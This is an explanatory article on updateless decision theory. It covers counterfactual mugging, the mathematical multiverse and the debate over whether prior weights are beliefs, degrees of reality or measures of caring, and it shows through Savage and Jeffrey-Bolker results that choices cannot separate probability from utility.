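# Probability as a measure of caring in updateless decision theory

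## Worlds, priors and choosing a policy in advance

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice in which an agent, before observing anything, chooses a single plan covering every situation it might meet, then follows that plan whatever it observes. The agent compares plans using numbers that it assigns to the different ways the world could go, and it never revises those numbers. They look like probabilities, but some proponents of the theory interpret each one as how much the agent cares about what happens in that world, rather than how strongly it believes that world is the real one.

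Updateless decision theory took shape on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and decision-making. Wei Dai posted the first version there on 13 August 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, but did not yet use the name. Philosophers had partly anticipated the theory, and Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, count David Gauthier's 1994 work among its forerunners.

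### Weights, utilities and conditioning

A possible world is a way things could go from beginning to end. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) represents each one as a computer program whose step-by-step run is that world's history. The agent is a subroutine that the program calls whenever the agent has to act.

Before it observes anything, the agent assigns each world w a prior weight μ(w). The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The weight of a set of worlds is the sum of its members' weights, so μ is a measure, a rule that assigns non-negative amounts to sets so that the amounts of non-overlapping sets add up. The term "weight" leaves open whether these are credences, or degrees of belief that something is true, which is disputed.

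The utility U of an outcome is a number that measures how good the agent finds it. To get the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility the act would bring in each world by that world's weight and adds up the products. An act that brings a utility of 10 in a world of weight 0.3 and 2 in a world of weight 0.7 has an expected utility of 3 + 1.4 = 4.4.

Conditioning is the textbook way to learn from evidence. The agent gives zero weight to every world that the evidence excludes and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. Dai's post uses the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, drawn one at a time without replacement. The colours can appear in 252 orders, and each order is a possible world with weight 1/252. The first ball is red in 126 of them, so "red first" has weight 0.5. If the first ball is red, conditioning sets the 126 worlds that begin with white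 to zero and doubles the weight of each of the others to 1/126. The second ball is also red in 56 of the surviving worlds, so "red second" now has weight 56/126, or about 0.444. This agrees with common sense, since four of the nine remaining balls are red.

### The updateless rule

A policy π is a rule that fixes an action for every observation the agent might make. With two possible observations and two possible actions there are four policies. An updateless agent chooses the policy π that maximises

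Σ_w μ(w) · U(w, π)

where U(w, π) is the utility of world w if the agent follows π there, and the sum runs over all the worlds. No observation enters the formula. When the agent does observe something, it looks up the action that π prescribes for that observation and performs it.

If an agent conditions first, it observes o, replaces μ(w) with the conditioned weight μ(w | o), and then chooses the act a that maximises Σ_w μ(w | o) · U(w, a).

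*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) explains that Dai's original algorithm waits for an input and picks the best output for that input alone, still without conditioning on it. Dai's revised version picks the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs in a single calculation that doesn't depend on the input. The two versions can give different results when copies of an agent must coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the number 1, the other sees the number 2, and both win only if one says "A" and the other "B". A copy that considers only its own reply has no reason to prefer either letter, but the mapping "1 to A, 2 to B" wins. The formula above is the revised version.

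The formula also assumes that total value is a weighted sum of the values in the separate worlds. Dai's framework is more general because it allows a utility function over combinations of histories, one for each world. This function reduces to weights plus a utility function for each world only if the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another.

In most situations the updateless agent and the conditioning agent do the same thing, and the urn shows why. In Dai's version the agent announces, before each draw, a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. A policy is a list of announcements, one for each sequence of colours the agent might have seen. Let p be the announcement for "one ball so far, red". In the 126 worlds that begin with white, p makes no difference, because the agent never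 uses that entry. In the other 126, the second ball is red in 56 and white in 70. The best p therefore maximises 56 · log p + 70 · log(1 − p), which gives 56/126, the same 0.444 that conditioning gives. The agent still gives weight to the worlds that begin with white, but they don't affect the choice because nothing in them depends on p. Doubling the weights of the remaining worlds would not change the best p either.

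This works on one condition: the agent's response to an observation must have no effect in the worlds where it never makes that observation.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case where the condition fails. Omega, an imaginary being that is perfectly honest and can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the player for $100. On heads it pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have handed over the $100 on tails. The player first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money, and the game will not be repeated.

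| Policy | Heads (weight ½) | Tails (weight ½) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If utility equals dollars, paying has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss and refusing has an expected value of $0, so the updateless agent pays. The conditioning agent has seen tails, so it gives the heads world weight 0 and the tails world weight 1, compares −$100 with $0, and refuses. Before the toss, though, the same agent would gladly have committed to paying. Nesov imagines a contract that makes the player pay a third party $1,000 for refusing Omega, but he rules it out because nobody knew of the game in time to sign one.

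Dai writes the case as a short program, with the sides of the coin swapped and a starting balance of $100. A payer ends with $0 or $10,100 and a refuser with $100 either way, so paying is again better by $4,950 on average. The program connects the two worlds through Omega's prediction routine, which runs in the world where the agent collects and works out what the agent would do on the input it receives in the other world. The routine need not be perfect. Paying is the better policy if it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. Nor does the coin have to be fair, because paying wins whenever the world with the prize has a prior weight above 100/10,100, just under 1%. The agent pays because of this weight, even though it knows that the coin fell the other way. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes two universes of equal weight, both of which the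 decision affects, so learning which one Omega has appeared in makes no difference.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an equivalent game without Omega. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance, and she may show it to Bob, who knows how she reasons. Bob states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her policy is to show low cards, Bob can tell that a hidden card is high, so she loses nothing on a low card and a dollar on a high one, 50¢ on average. If she never shows a card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25¢ every time. But once she holds a low card, showing it would save her that 25¢. If Alice conditions on her card, she therefore shows low cards and loses a dollar whenever she draws a high one.

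Whether the $100 is well spent is disputed. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents who follow either of the two most common decision theories refuse Omega when asked, though they would see the value of agreeing beforehand. These are causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would cause, and evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the outcomes are, supposing the agent performs them. This pattern conflicts with dynamic consistency, which *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* formulates as the principle that a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if it is rational to carry out at each step.

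Soares and Fallenstein go further and claim that wherever the two methods differ, agents that select policies do better. They point out that an agent that selects policies can always pick the policy of conditioning, while an agent that conditions cannot always imitate the best policy. Their example is blackmail. A researcher who can predict a rich trading agent has a computer virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only when sure that the agent will pay. An agent with a policy of refusing therefore never faces the virus. An agent that conditions will reason, once the virus is out, that losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can predict that it will pay, and so releases the virus.

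The blackmail case is persuasive partly because the agent loses nothing by refusing in the world that actually comes about. Counterfactual mugging is a harder test because the payer loses $100 and never gets it back. Policy selection does better when the score is the sum over all worlds at their prior weights, but refusing to pay does better when only the tails world is scored. Critics prefer the second kind of standard. *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses a game in which a predictor fills two boxes according to what it expects an agent to do. The agent can then see the contents and may take one or both. On the critic's view, taking both is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though most people who take one box leave with $1 million. By the same standard, a player who has seen tails should keep the $100.

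Choosing everything in advance also has a practical limit. *Embedded Agency* observes that it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. This is no trouble when the prior already contains all the possibilities, but an agent of limited size has no such prior.

### Worlds that may all exist

So far the world where the coin lands differently has been only a possibility. Such worlds would be real if either of two hypotheses, one from physics and one from metaphysics, were true.

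The first is many-worlds quantum mechanics, which goes back to Hugh Everett in 1957. Textbooks usually present a quantum experiment as yielding one of its possible outcomes at random. On the many-worlds view, all the outcomes occur, each in a different world, and these worlds exist in parallel in the same space and time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) explains. The encyclopedia also notes that this view removes fundamental randomness and action at a distance from physics. The parallel worlds are branches of one physical history, so together they make up a single possible world in the sense defined above. They also differ in size, in a sense that the physicist Lev Vaidman named their "measure of existence". Vaidman, who defends the many-worlds view, concedes in *Ontology of the Wave Function and the Many-Worlds Interpretation*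 that physicists are far from consensus on how to interpret quantum theory. A player who believed in branches might willingly pay Omega because the $100 buys $10,000 for another version of the player in another branch. Nesov's postscript rules out this reason by stipulating that the coin is deterministic and falls the same way in nearly every branch.

The second hypothesis is the mathematical multiverse, the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematical structure exists physically and that our universe is one of them. He ranks it Level IV, the highest of his multiverses. *The mathematical universe*, an introduction on LessWrong, reaches the idea through a thought experiment. The inhabitants of a simulated universe would notice nothing if the computer paused for a billion years or another machine took over. The computer only works out facts that hold whether or not anyone computes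 them, so switching it off for good should make no difference to the inhabitants either. The same goes for a universe that nobody ever simulated. The argument assumes that a mind is nothing over and above its structure, and the introduction reports that some readers reject this premise because of the conclusion. It also raises a problem for the hypothesis itself. For every world with simple laws, there are countless others with the same laws plus an arbitrary exception somewhere. If all of them count equally, an orderly world like ours seems extremely unlikely, so anyone who accepts the hypothesis has reason to want unequal weights.

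Dai recommends Level IV as the default setting for decision theory, where an agent has preferences over all mathematical structures and tries to improve whichever parts of mathematics depend logically on its choices. His first reason is that nobody can rule out that all these structures exist. His second is that people may care about mathematical structures directly, in which case the structures need not exist physically.

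His argument for the weights shifts between the same two ideas. He starts with uncertainty about which program our universe is, then asks for preferences over every program it may be, and ends with a probability distribution as a way of writing those preferences down. If the distribution stands for ordinary belief, it should change when the player sees tails, and it does not. If every world exists, the distribution can't be a belief about which one is real, though an agent may still wonder which of them it is in. Writers on the subject have given four different accounts of what the weights μ(w) are, if the agent never revises them and all the worlds may exist, and only one of these treats them as measures of caring.

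## Four readings of a prior weight

Wei Dai set out all four accounts later in 2009, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, and wrote that he had considered and held them at one time or another. They all use the same numbers in the same formula, but they differ over how many possible worlds are real and what it means to give a world a weight of, say, 0.3.

### The readings and Dai's objections

The most familiar reading is that only one possible world is real and the weights are credences about which one it is. A weight of 0.3 means the agent is 30% confident that history goes that way. Dai considers this the mainstream view and had assumed it in an earlier post. He has three objections. It seems arbitrary that this world rather than another is the real one. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so if only one is real, we are extremely lucky that it contains us. And nobody has any information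 about how the real world was picked, so nobody has grounds for preferring one set of weights to another.

Suppose instead that all possible worlds are real. An agent may still not know which of them it is in, and the weights could be beliefs about that. But before the agent has observed anything, it has no reason to think it is in one world rather than another, which suggests equal weights. Dai objects that the weights can't all be equal, and gives the example of one world for each whole number. If every world gets the same positive weight, however small, the total is infinite, and if every world gets zero, the total is zero, so equal weights can't sum to 1.

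Some readers replied that a uniform distribution does exist over a continuous range, such as the numbers between 0 and 1. Another reader pointed out that "uniform" depends on how one measures distances between worlds. If a number x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it has an even chance of falling below 1/2. Its square then has an even chance of falling below 1/4, so the square is not uniformly distributed. Worlds labelled by x could just as well be labelled by x², so someone has to choose which label the distribution should be uniform over.

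On the reading that people on LessWrong call "reality fluid", worlds are real to different degrees, and the weight measures how real each one is. Vaidman's "measure of existence" is a similar idea for the branches of a single quantum history. Dai again finds it arbitrary that some worlds should be more real than others. He also points out that an agent with no observations can't work out the weights, because it knows nothing about the process that determines how real each world is.

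The remaining possibility is that all the worlds are real and the weight measures how much the agent cares about each. Dai explains this by noting that decision theory multiplies the weights by utilities, which doesn't require a weight to be a belief. He objects that it seems arbitrary which worlds an agent cares more about, but adds that this may matter less on this reading because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values.

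One reader suspected that the four readings differ only in how they use the word "real". If "real" means "in the world I inhabit", only one world is real. If it means "possible", they all are, and if it means "important to me", the caring reading follows. Another reader asked why anyone needs an interpretation if behaviour is the same under all four. Dai answered that the readings suggest different ways of finding the right prior and different approaches to decision theory. Someone who thinks the weights describe reality will look for facts about it, while someone who thinks they express caring will look for arguments about what to care about.

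One reader also objected that probability need not mean the same thing in every case. In blackjack the next card is already on top of the deck, and the probability of going bust measures the player's ignorance. But when a photon can pass through either of two slits, the reader thought that the probabilities describe something in the world. This distinction doesn't settle Dai's question, because in his framework the probability of a particular card is the combined weight of the worlds in which that card is on top, and one can still ask what those weights represent.

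### What it means to care more about a world

Caring more about a world does not mean wanting that world to be the actual one. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, makes this distinction in *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*. He imagines an unfair coin that lands heads with probability 90%. On the caring reading, he cares nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads as about those in which it lands tails. He would therefore rather get a dollar if the coin lands heads than if it lands tails, but this doesn't mean he wants it to land heads.

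If utility equals dollars, the dollar on heads is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to him and the dollar on tails 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. He would be indifferent between $1 on heads and $9 on tails. If he also holds a ticket that pays $1,000 on tails and nothing on heads, he will hope for tails, but his weights are still 0.9 and 0.1, and he will still prefer the extra dollar on heads. His hopes depend on the utilities, which measure how good things are in each world, while the weight measures how much an improvement in that world counts.

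A reader asked Garrabrant whether caring more about not losing than about winning would change the odds. Under this distinction, it would not. Someone who hates losing assigns a very low utility to the worlds where they lose, but the weights of those worlds stay the same. Garrabrant uses the coin to argue that a person can be mistaken about the odds even if probabilities are a matter of caring.

### The argument from arbitrariness

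Dai's main argument starts from the premise that a prior is supposed to represent the agent's total ignorance before it has observed anything. But any definite set of weights contains information. If one world has twice the weight of another, an agent that supposedly knows nothing already favours the first.

The best-known candidate for a neutral prior is the universal distribution, which gives more weight to worlds that shorter computer programs generate. But a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, and Dai asks where the information about which machine to use came from. *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, an Astral Codex Ten post defending the mathematical multiverse, concedes that although shorter programs are simpler within a given programming language, it is unclear what would determine which language the universe uses.

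David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, shows why the choice of machine matters in practice. Suppose a friend says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. On an ordinary machine, it takes a long program to describe the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door at this moment. On a contrived machine with Bigfoot built into its language, the program is very short, so the friend's estimate could be reasonable. Defenders of the universal distribution reply that changing the machine changes the probabilities by at most a constant factor, and that the predictions converge with unlimited evidence. Matolcsi answers that he doesn't have unlimited evidence and has to decide now whether to go next door.

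Dai considers one way out, which is that people may have information before they observe anything because evolution built it into their genes. He replies that we can trust such an inherited prior only to the extent that evolution worked roughly like conditioning on evidence. In that case the inherited prior is the result of earlier learning, which also needed a starting point. That "prior of evolution" would again have to represent total ignorance.

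Dai leans towards the caring reading because it is, in his words, "the most tolerant of arbitrariness", which matters if every prior is arbitrary. If the weights are beliefs about which world is real, there is a fact for them to match, and choosing them without evidence is a guess. If they measure reality fluid, each world has a certain amount of it, and an agent with different weights is wrong and has no way of finding out. If the weights express caring, there is no such fact. A parent who cares more about their own children than about strangers' children doesn't need evidence that their own children deserve it.

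This is a better reason to find the caring reading comfortable than to think it true. A commenter called kokotajlod made this point in February 2014, under Benya's *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014). He was arguing against Garrabrant, who holds that there is no objective measure over the multiverse and cares more about simple worlds. In kokotajlod's view, a person can protect any theory from awkward predictions by choosing suitable values. For example, someone who thinks that everything physically possible happens somewhere might also believe that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter. When challenged, they could say that infinitely many copies of them live in solar systems with such a teapot, and that they care most about those copies.

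Garrabrant accepted that there is no objective difference between the teapot believer and himself. He compared the case to killing, which really is bad from his point of view and would not stop being bad if he changed his mind. In the same way, he said, simple worlds really are more important from his point of view. This position is consistent, but it leaves him with nothing to say to the teapot believer except that they care about different things. Matolcsi finds that kind of answer unsatisfying in the Bigfoot case. He thinks the friend's 50% is wrong in some important sense, unlike a preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla.

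Dai's own view of values is less permissive. In the discussion under his post, he wrote that preferences are not completely arbitrary, because moral philosophy has arguments about what people should prefer, though these are generally much weaker than the arguments about rationality. On this view, the teapot believer may be wrong to care so much about teapots. But the view also removes some of the tolerance that made the caring reading attractive. If some ways of distributing one's caring are better than others, an agent still has to find a good one, and most people's moral views give no guidance on which machine should be used to measure the length of a program.

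The argument does move the difficulty into ethics, and Dai writes that the caring reading can be seen as adding another hard problem to the pile called "values", where it may never be solved. Moving it there still helps, because people have some ways, however poor, of arguing about what to care about, but no way to investigate a process that makes some worlds more real than others. In 2014, also in the discussion under Benya's post, Dai said that progress would probably require a better understanding of ethics. Humans don't have a built-in utility function, so it isn't clear what it means for them to have certain values, let alone which values they should have.

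### The fit with updateless choice

Dai's second reason is that the caring reading suits updateless decision theory. He regards conditioning as an approximation to updateless choice that works in most situations. In counterfactual mugging, the player still gives heads a weight of one half after seeing tails. That weight makes no sense as a belief about how the coin fell. As a measure of caring, it can stay the same, because learning which world one is in need not change how much one cares about the others.

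This counts against both readings on which the weights are beliefs, whether about which world is real or about which world the agent is in. It doesn't count against reality fluid, because if the heads world and the tails world are equally real, they remain equally real after the player has seen tails. An agent that wants good outcomes in every world, in proportion to how real the world is, would pay Omega too. One reader who replied to Garrabrant accepts updateless decision theory, thinks that all possibilities coexist, and weights them by simplicity, but says that the weights measure how real each possibility is, whereas Garrabrant treats them as part of the utility function. The choice between caring and reality fluid therefore rests mostly on the argument from arbitrariness.

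### Who holds which reading

Dai wrote in 2009 only that he leaned towards the caring reading. On 10 February 2014 he said that he had not been sure of it in 2009 and that his basic position had not changed. Four days later, when Benya's post appeared, he was still discussing how to distribute one's caring on the assumption that the caring reading was the right approach.

Garrabrant is more committed. By February 2014 he defended the view that there is no objective measure over the multiverse and that the weights are his own, although he also wrote that he was confused about much of his philosophy. He was surprised that 99 comments on LessWrong had produced no significant rebuttal. He allowed that an objective measure might exist, and said he would adopt it in place of his own if somebody proved that it did.

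*PSA* (2026), a LessWrong post about the debate, counts Dai, Garrabrant and the researcher Paul Christiano on the caring side. It counts Tegmark, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and UDASSA on the side of an objective prior or "reality fluid". UDASSA is a proposal that applies the universal distribution to observer-moments, each of which is one observer's experience at one time. The post criticizes the caring reading as unmotivated, because our probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on our preferences, and reality fluid as partly dependent on an arbitrary choice of machine.

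The author would rather do without a measure and instead add up everything that matters across all the infinitely many possible realities, using a number system in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. But in such a system the result of an infinite sum seems to depend on the order of its terms. The author suspects that the only principled order may be one given by a universal machine, which would bring back the problem of choosing a machine.

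## Why choices cannot separate probability from caring

Expected utility multiplies each weight by a utility, and only the product affects a choice. Someone who knew every choice an agent would make could therefore work out the products, but not how much of each came from the weight and how much from the utility.

### The same bets from different beliefs

In Garrabrant's unfair coin example, an agent gives heads a weight of 0.9 and tails a weight of 0.1, and values a dollar at 1 in either world. A second agent gives each side a weight of 0.5, but values a dollar at 1.8 if the coin lands heads and 0.2 if it lands tails. Multiplying weight by value gives the same results for both agents, since 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A bet that pays x dollars on heads and y dollars on tails is therefore worth 0.9x + 0.1y to each of them. Both will accept a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $10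 on tails, and both will refuse it if the possible loss rises to $20. No bet on this coin will make them act differently, although one thinks heads very likely and the other thinks the coin is fair.

The same trick works for any number of worlds. Start with weights μ(w) and utilities U(w, π), and choose any other positive weights ν(w) that sum to 1. Then set

U′(w, π) = (μ(w) / ν(w)) · U(w, π) + k(w)

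where k(w) is any fixed number for each world. Multiplying U′ by ν(w) gives back μ(w) · U(w, π), plus an amount that no policy can change. The two descriptions therefore rank all policies in the same order. In the coin example the ratios are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and k is zero.

The numbers k(w) also affect what an agent hopes for. Garrabrant's agent, holding a ticket that pays $1,000 on tails, hopes for tails. A large enough k for the heads world would make it hope for heads without changing any of its bets. If nothing the agent does affects which world comes about, its choices don't reveal its hopes either.

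The same exchange is possible in counterfactual mugging. A player who gives each side of the coin a weight of one half values the policy of paying Omega at 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950. Another player could give heads a weight of only 0.01 but value money there 50 times as much, so the $10,000 prize still contributes 0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000. If money on tails is worth 0.5/0.99 of its usual value to this player, the $100 payment still subtracts 50, and the total is again 4,950. This assumes that value is a weighted sum across worlds.

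### Prizes that are worth the same everywhere

Decision theorists have methods for deriving a unique probability function from choices. The best known is the statistician Leonard Savage's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. Savage infers which of two events an agent considers more likely from which one it would rather bet on for the same prize. For example, an agent that would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if it snows considers rain more likely. Savage proves that if an agent has enough such preferences, and they satisfy his consistency axioms, exactly one probability function fits them.

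Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann reached a similar result in 1963 by adding lotteries with known chances, like the spin of a roulette wheel. If an agent is indifferent between a prize on heads and a lottery ticket with a 90% chance of winning the same prize, its probability for heads is 0.9.

Both methods assume that the prize is worth the same whichever event occurs. The second agent in the coin example violates this assumption. It thinks the coin is fair but values a dollar nine times as much if the coin lands heads as if it lands tails, so either method would give 0.9 as its probability of heads.

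The probability inferred from an agent's choices is unique only once someone has decided which prize is worth the same in every world. Suppose a loaf of bread costs $1 if the coin lands heads and $9 if it lands tails. An agent is indifferent between $1 on heads and $9 on tails, and since either sum buys one loaf, it is also indifferent between a loaf on heads and a loaf on tails. Its probability for heads is 0.9 if a dollar is worth the same in both worlds, but 0.5 if a loaf is. The agent's choices are the same in either case. In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point about state-dependent utility, which is utility that varies with the state of the world.

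Savage can answer that if a thing's value depends on the state, the description of the outcome is incomplete. A bathing suit is worth more at the beach than at the tennis courts, so the proper outcomes are "a bathing suit at the beach" and "a bathing suit at the tennis courts". But for each outcome, Savage also needs an act that produces it in every state. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected in 1965 that some act would then have to produce total bliss for everyone even in a state where a meteor has wiped out the human race. In the bread example, some act would have to produce "a dollar when a loaf costs $9" even on heads, when a loaf costs $1.

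With ordinary bets, common sense often picks a suitable constant, and one can ask the agent what it plans to buy. This is harder with whole possible worlds, because a world's entire history is the outcome, and no two worlds have the same history. An agent might decide that an hour of a given pain is equally bad in every world. That would make its weights unique, but only because of how it decided to count pain. It could instead have put the difference between worlds into the utility of pain. This decision is harmless on the caring reading, because the weights and the utilities both describe what the agent cares about. On the belief reading, one of the two descriptions is wrong, and we can't tell which from the agent's choices.

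### Jeffrey's theory and the Bolker transformation

Richard Jeffrey's theory, from his book *The Logic of Decision*, doesn't need constant prizes. Savage attaches probabilities to events and utilities to outcomes, whereas Jeffrey attaches both to propositions, such as "I have a swim". He interprets the utility of a proposition as its news value, or how glad the agent would be to learn it was true. It is the average utility of the ways the proposition could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. If a swim without cramp is worth 10, a swim with cramp is worth −10, and one swim in ten brings cramp, "I have a swim" is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

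In this theory, an agent never has to compare impossible gambles, such as one in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, reports that Jeffrey considered this the theory's main advantage. But because the theory uses fewer preferences, it determines probabilities less precisely.

Write P(A) for the probability of a proposition A, U(A) for its utility and Q(A) for the product P(A) · U(A). The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved exactly how much freedom remains. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, presents the theorems as a foundation for Jeffrey's theory. A second pair P′ and Q′ represents the same preferences if and only if

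P′ = cQ + dP and Q′ = aQ + bP

for constants a, b, c and d with ad − bc > 0, provided that P′ is positive for every possible proposition and equals 1 for a proposition that is certain. The utility changes from U to (aU + b)/(cU + d).

The formula becomes simpler if the certain proposition has a utility of 0 in both descriptions, since it is no news at all. Then b = 0 and d = 1, which leaves

P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + cU(A)) and U′(A) = aU(A) / (1 + cU(A)).

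If c is positive, good news becomes more probable and less good, while bad news becomes less probable and worse. If c is negative, these changes are reversed.

An example from Abram Demski's *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* makes this concrete. A traveller can take the left or the right path and is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. In L-world the left path leads to a golden city (utility 1) and the right path to badlands full of bandits (−1). In R-world the right path leads to a fairly nice village (0.5) and the left path to a nasty swamp (−0.5). The traveller also begins by thinking it equally likely to take either path. Demski transforms the numbers by a 30-degree rotation, but a = 1 and c = −0.5 in the formula above give simpler figures:

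| World and path | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-world, left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| L-world, right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| R-world, left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| R-world, right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |

In the original description the left path is worth 0.25 and the right path −0.25. In the new one they are worth about 0.29 and −0.22, so the traveller still goes left. But the new beliefs are strange because they connect the choice of path with which world the traveller is in, which the original beliefs did not. The probability of L-world is now about 29% if the traveller goes left and 67% if it goes right.

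One reader objected that an action can't be correlated with a hidden fact in this way, and concluded that the picture doesn't suit decision-making. Demski agreed that the correlation is weird but said it follows from Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms. One can choose axioms that rule it out, as Savage does, but Demski considers that cheating. Another reader pointed out that an agent may believe its action is independent of which world it is in, which would exclude the new description. But that belief is an additional fact that the agent's preferences don't contain.

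Jeffrey's theory permits fewer exchanges than the coin example did. In that example, any positive weights could serve as probabilities, because the agent compared only policies, and no policy changed the weights of the worlds. In Jeffrey's theory the agent ranks every proposition, including ones it can't bring about, and this constrains the probabilities. If a, b and c are mutually exclusive and equally probable, and the agent prefers a to b and b to c, it must also prefer "a or c" to "b or c", because the average utility of a and c is higher than that of b and c. An agent with the opposite preference can't have given a, b and c equal probabilities, whatever its utilities.

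If a proposition has a utility of 0, meaning that learning it would be neither good nor bad news, the formula leaves its probability unchanged. L-world keeps its probability of 0.5 in the table because its good path and its bad path cancel out, giving it a utility of 0.

On Jeffrey's theory, choices can reveal all of an agent's probabilities only if the agent's utilities have no upper limit and no lower limit. In that case, a positive c would give a sufficiently terrible proposition a negative probability, and a negative c would do the same to a sufficiently wonderful one, so c has to be 0 and all the probabilities are fixed. Broome adds that nobody has given a clear account of what makes preferences unbounded in this sense.

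### What Nesov and Demski concluded

Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, brought this exchange into the LessWrong discussion in 2009. He called Q "shouldness" and treated it as a second probability measure on an equal footing with P, so a proposition's utility is Q divided by P. Nesov concluded that a prior is half of a preference, so fully choosing a prior requires working out one's values.

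Demski credits Garrabrant with turning this into geometry. Each proposition is an arrow, with P as its horizontal coordinate and Q as its vertical one. If A and B can't both be true, the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of their arrows. The steeper the arrow, the better the proposition. Rotating the diagram changes every P and Q but keeps the arrows in the same order, at least as long as they all stay to the right of the vertical axis. Which direction counts as "probability" is therefore partly a choice of axes.

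Demski thinks the picture suggests that probability and utility are "meaningless in isolation", and in this light he finds it somewhat more natural to think of probabilities as a caring measure than as approximations to reality fluid. But he sees it as a weakness that the framework requires an agent to have a preference between any two events, including events it cannot control.

Readers were divided over how much this proves. One called it a cool mathematical trick. Another argued that if the theory starts from preferences alone, there is no reason to call the denominator of the ratio "probability", and that if it is a caring measure, it should appear before anyone does the mathematics. This objection applies whether the denominator is read as probability or as caring, because the theorem shows that a pair of numbers will reproduce the preferences but doesn't establish what either number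 represents.

The risk-neutral measure in finance is an example of moving value into the probabilities. Suppose a boom and a recession are equally likely, and an extra dollar is worth 0.5 to an investor in a boom and 1.5 in a recession. Multiplying each probability by the value of a dollar gives 0.25 and 0.75. An analyst can treat these products as probabilities, count every dollar as worth 1, and get the same prices for bets on the economy. One reader remarked that such numbers "feel" like probabilities, but analysts routinely use them to price derivatives without having to believe that a recession has a 75% chance.

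### Whether evidence breaks the tie

So far the agents have seen no evidence. Evidence might seem to distinguish beliefs from values, because people revise their beliefs in response to it.

Suppose a witness who is right three times out of four reports that the coin landed tails. The first agent began with weights of 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails. The worlds that fit the report have weights of 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 for heads and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 for tails, which conditioning rescales to 0.75 and 0.25. The second agent began with 0.5 for each, and the same steps give it 0.25 for heads and 0.75 for tails. The first agent still thinks heads likely and the second now thinks tails likely, but they continue to bet alike. The first values a dollar on heads at 0.75 and a dollar on tails at 0.25. The second values them at 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45 and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, so both value a dollar on heads three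 times as much as a dollar on tails.

The two descriptions always rank acts the same way after evidence E. The first scores an act by adding up μ(w) · U(w) over the worlds that remain and dividing by μ(E). The second adds up ν(w) · U′(w) over the same worlds, which gives the same sum when k is zero, and divides by ν(E). Each divisor is the same for every act, so it can't change the order, and neither can the constants k(w). In Jeffrey's theory, an agent who has learned B compares "A and B" with "C and B", and two descriptions that rank all propositions the same way also rank these the same way. An updateless agent doesn't update on evidence, so the products stay as they were from the start.

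A long run of evidence can distinguish two particular agents by their bets. Suppose one expects heads 90% of the time but is willing to learn, while the other is certain that the coin is fair and always values a dollar nine times as much after heads. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the first will bet at roughly even odds and the second will still bet at nine to one. But all of the first agent's choices also fit a description on which it is certain that the coin is fair and the value it places on a dollar depends on the entire sequence of tosses so far. That description is contrived, because the value of a dollar has to shift with each toss exactly as a belief would.

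This is a reason to prefer describing that agent in terms of belief, but it doesn't count against reading a prior as a measure of caring, because that reading changes neither the weights nor the value of money.

### What behaviour permits

The results therefore show that an agent that cares about worlds in proportion to its weights acts the same way as one that believes in them to that degree. This removes one possible objection to the caring reading, but it doesn't show that anyone's weights are measures of caring, because the same agent could hold them as beliefs.

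In the discussion under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, one participant asked others to imagine a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real. Would they start putting all their money into lottery tickets, because they could now care most about the worlds where they win? If their behaviour would stay more or less the same, the participant suggested, they must already care more about simple worlds. But people would also leave their money where it was if they thought that simple worlds were more real, or that they were more likely to be in one.

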